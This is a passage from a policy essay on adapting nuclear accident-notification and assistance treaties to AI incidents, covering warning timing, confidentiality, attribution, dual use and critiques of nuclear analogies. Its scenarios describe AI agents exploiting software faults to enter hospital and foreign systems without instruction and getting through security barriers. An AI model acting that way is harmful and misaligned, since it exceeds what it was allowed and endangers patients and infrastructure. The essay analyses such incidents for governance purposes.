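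Some warnings would be more useful if they went to an industry rather than to countries. If an AI agent exploits a fault in payment software, every bank that uses the software needs to know. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which brings together national financial authorities, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The Board could do this without waiting for a new agreement between states.

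### What notice within hours could still do

The fallout from Chernobyl took at least a day to reach Sweden. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* contrasts industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI failures that could spread across connected networks in minutes. Governments cannot exchange information that quickly.

Most of an emergency happens after the first few minutes. Suppose an AI agent finds a fault in a program that hospitals use to exchange scans. The agent starts at 02:00 and has entered the systems of 300 hospitals in 12 countries by 02:10. The developer notices at 05:00, and a warning reaches every government at 06:00.

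| Part of the response | Would a warning at 06:00 help? |
|---|---|
| Keeping the agent out of the first 300 hospitals | No, it entered them nearly four hours earlier |
| Protecting other hospitals that use the program | Yes, they can disconnect it |
| Changing passwords that the agent copied | Yes, unless someone has already used them |
| Caring for patients | Yes, hospitals can postpone the morning's operations |
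| Preserving evidence | Yes, many systems overwrite their logs only after days or weeks |
| Deciding whether a foreign government is attacking | Yes, if nobody has retaliated yet |

The known incidents have also been slower than the example. The attack on Hugging Face lasted for days, and the weakness in the Medicare portal was still there when OpenAI's warning arrived. In both cases a warning within hours of the first intrusion would have come early enough to help, but nobody had the information needed to send one.

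The first ten minutes of an AI emergency need automatic protection, such as a system that cuts off any agent that contacts a network address outside its test environment. Similarly, a nuclear reactor can shut itself down in seconds, and its operators call the authorities afterwards.

### What a notice gives away

A useful AI notice is more sensitive than a nuclear source term (the description of a radioactive release), which seldom contains a secret. The AI notice may reveal both a software fault and that a developer's model can defeat a particular defence. War on the Rocks (2026) identifies reluctance to disclose capabilities as an obstacle to AI arms control, and the same reluctance would affect accident reports.

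Researchers who find a software fault usually tell the maker privately and publish the details after a repair or an agreed delay. A notice could follow this pattern, with protective steps in the first message and the technical cause weeks later. A criminal learns much less from "Disconnect this program and change these passwords" than from an account of how the agent got in.

Capabilities are harder to handle because no repair can remove them. If a government reports that an American AI agent got through a type of barrier that experts considered secure, its rivals learn that this is possible and may try to reproduce it. A government would probably leave such details out. An AI treaty should allow governments to keep the full explanation secret but require them to share what recipients need to protect themselves.

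### An accident that looks like an attack

In 1986 Swedish researchers could tell from the mixture of radionuclides that the fallout came from a reactor, not a bomb. Investigators of a computer intrusion have no equivalent test, because a spy, a criminal and a malfunctioning AI agent can use the same tools and leave similar traces.

An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes how one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity. The other country could mistake this response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Jiang proposes a military hotline on which a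 government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that such a hotline would work. Chinese officials refused American calls during the February 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, and she writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. Washington's hotline to Moscow, set up in 1963, is a somewhat more encouraging example because it shows that rivals can get a message through, though the recipient may not believe it. According to War on the Rocks, Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

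An AI notice would need to include an item missing from Article 5 of the Early Notification Convention: whether the sender's government ordered the action, and what evidence it can offer. The sender could, for example, stop the agent at an agreed minute while the victim watches. This would show that the sender could now control the agent, but would not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

Under the European code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Governments would need the same protection, because a rival might otherwise treat a good-faith accident report as an admission of an attack.

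### Assistance from a rival

France and Israel could send radiation monitors to Brazil in 1987 without learning any Brazilian secrets. In an AI emergency, a foreign team that removes an AI agent from a power company's network may see how the whole network works. Letting the team examine the model that caused the damage could also expose the developer's most valuable property.

Hatz's review describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that sharing information about the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side might expose sensitive information. Most AI assistance would probably require the same cooperation and trust. For example, an American electricity company would be unlikely to let Chinese engineers into its control room, however serious the emergency.

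Much useful help, however, does not require access to the victim's networks. The country where an agent is running can shut it down, and its developer can list the systems the agent contacted. Other countries can send replacement computers or instructions for detecting the agent. For work inside a network, the victim could choose a team from a friendly or neutral country. The Assistance Convention already lets the requesting state choose who helps, so this part needs little change.

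### Civil and military uses of the same model

The exemption for nuclear weapons in Article 3 of the Early Notification Convention is tolerable because a warhead is a distinct object. Military AI has no such boundary with civilian AI, because the same model can write letters for a hospital and help an army analyse intelligence or choose targets. If a treaty exempted military AI, a government could claim the exemption for nearly any leading model that its armed forces used.

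RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* disputes the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most proliferation crises arose because governments disagreed about where the line was, and they had to negotiate it. Governments could negotiate a line for AI too, but they would first need categories they could tell apart, as they could tell a reactor from a warhead.

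It would be better to define the duty to report by the event. A government would have to report any AI agent that entered a foreign civilian system without being instructed to, whether a company or an army ran the agent. Deliberate intelligence operations would fall outside the treaty, because governments would not report them anyway. A government could still hide an accident by treating it as a deliberate operation and not reporting it, so the rule would work best where the victim or another country had its own evidence.

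### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Most of the argument about nuclear analogies for AI concerns weapons and inspections, not accident reporting. In a 2023 Chatham House comment, *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis objected that talk of a threat on the scale of nuclear war was distorting the debate about regulation. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also holds that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction.

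*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives three reasons why the non-proliferation framework does not suit AI. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Second, bombs and reactors need uranium or plutonium, which suppliers can withhold, but smugglers have taken advanced chips into China and anyone can copy a trained model. Third, even one crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

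The last two reasons are strong objections to a treaty that restricts who may have AI, but they matter less for accident reporting, which restricts nobody's access. Copying still creates a serious problem for reporting, because a government can list its reactors but not every computer that runs a downloaded model. A duty to notify would reach known developers and large data centres but miss many other users.

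Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Gomez and colleagues note that its rules require investigations of near-misses without assigning blame. Preferring the aviation model is therefore compatible with accident reporting, and may even favour a wider reporting duty than the nuclear one.

The role of private companies is a more serious objection to a notification treaty between states. Hatz attributes it to Klyman and Piliero, Sepasspour, and Stewart, among others. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* cites a *Foreign Affairs* article that makes the same point and adds that the nuclear comparison makes nuclear control look more successful than it was. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* argues that state ownership made nuclear technology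 easier to regulate but did not prevent accidents. Domestic reporting laws could partly answer the objection about private companies, at least for large developers.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's CISAC, criticises comparisons between AI and the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and its subtitle suggests nuclear winter as a closer analogy. This is a good argument against treating every AI harm as an emergency, but not against a treaty limited to sudden incidents, such as an intrusion that is still spreading.

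Belfield defends an international AI agency against three common criticisms. He argues that governments agree to a remarkable degree about the danger to national security, although critics say they do not agree on the risks. Where scientists are unsure, he expects tests of new models to supply evidence. He answers the criticism that software is intangible by arguing that training the largest models needs hardware that inspectors can monitor. He also rejects the claim that the IAEA is a failure, writing that most assessments find it remarkably successful.

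He acknowledges that his reply about hardware depends on large models continuing to need enormous computing power. That reply also supports inspections of training more than warnings about agents. His reply about evidence has held up better, because the incidents of 2026 gave governments actual cases to discuss.

Ortega defends nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms as models for AI because an accident in any of them could quickly kill thousands of people. A similar potential death toll is a reason to want an incident system for AI, but it does not show that the same procedures would work. Hatz avoids this difficulty by defending the comparison more modestly, as a source of warnings and ideas. She also finds in her review that many writers reject copying any single institution and prefer to combine parts of several.

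### Verdicts on each feature

| Feature of the nuclear system | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points staffed at all hours | Transfers | Any warning needs a reader, and developers can name contacts too |
| Short first message, details later | Transfers | Log analysis takes weeks, while protective steps can start at once |
| Relay office that authenticates messages | Transfers | It can confirm the sender without judging the cause |
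| Regular exercises | Transfers | Unanswered calls and unread inboxes show up in any field |
| Stricter regional and bilateral agreements | Transfers | Neighbours and allies can accept lower triggers than the whole world |
| Requesting state directs foreign helpers | Transfers | Few governments would accept help on other terms |
| State's duty covers companies | Transfers with changes | Governments need domestic reporting laws, and some users of copied models would remain out of reach |
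| Article 5 list of data | Transfers with changes | It needs items on protective steps and on whether a government ordered the action |
| Warning the states that may be affected | Transfers with changes | No wind map exists, so a general notice has to supplement direct calls |
| Confidential information | Transfers with changes | Technical details can wait for repairs, but protective advice cannot |
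| Register of teams and equipment | Transfers with changes | Rivals will mostly offer help that needs no access to networks or models |
| Immunity for helpers | Transfers with changes | It must not cover the original damage if the developer is also the helper |
| Quick entry into force and provisional application | Transfers with changes | The treaty would achieve little without the states where the leading developers are based |
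| Undefined threshold judged by the reporting state | Fails | With no unit of harm, other states could hardly challenge the judgement; a list of events should replace it |
| Detection by neighbours' monitoring stations | Fails | Nothing drifts across the border; preserved logs and reports from victims can fill only part of the gap |
| Voluntary reporting of weapon accidents | Fails | Civil and military users share models, so the exemption could cover most of them |
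| Amendments that bind only the states accepting them | Fails | Triggers would go out of date faster than governments could revise them |
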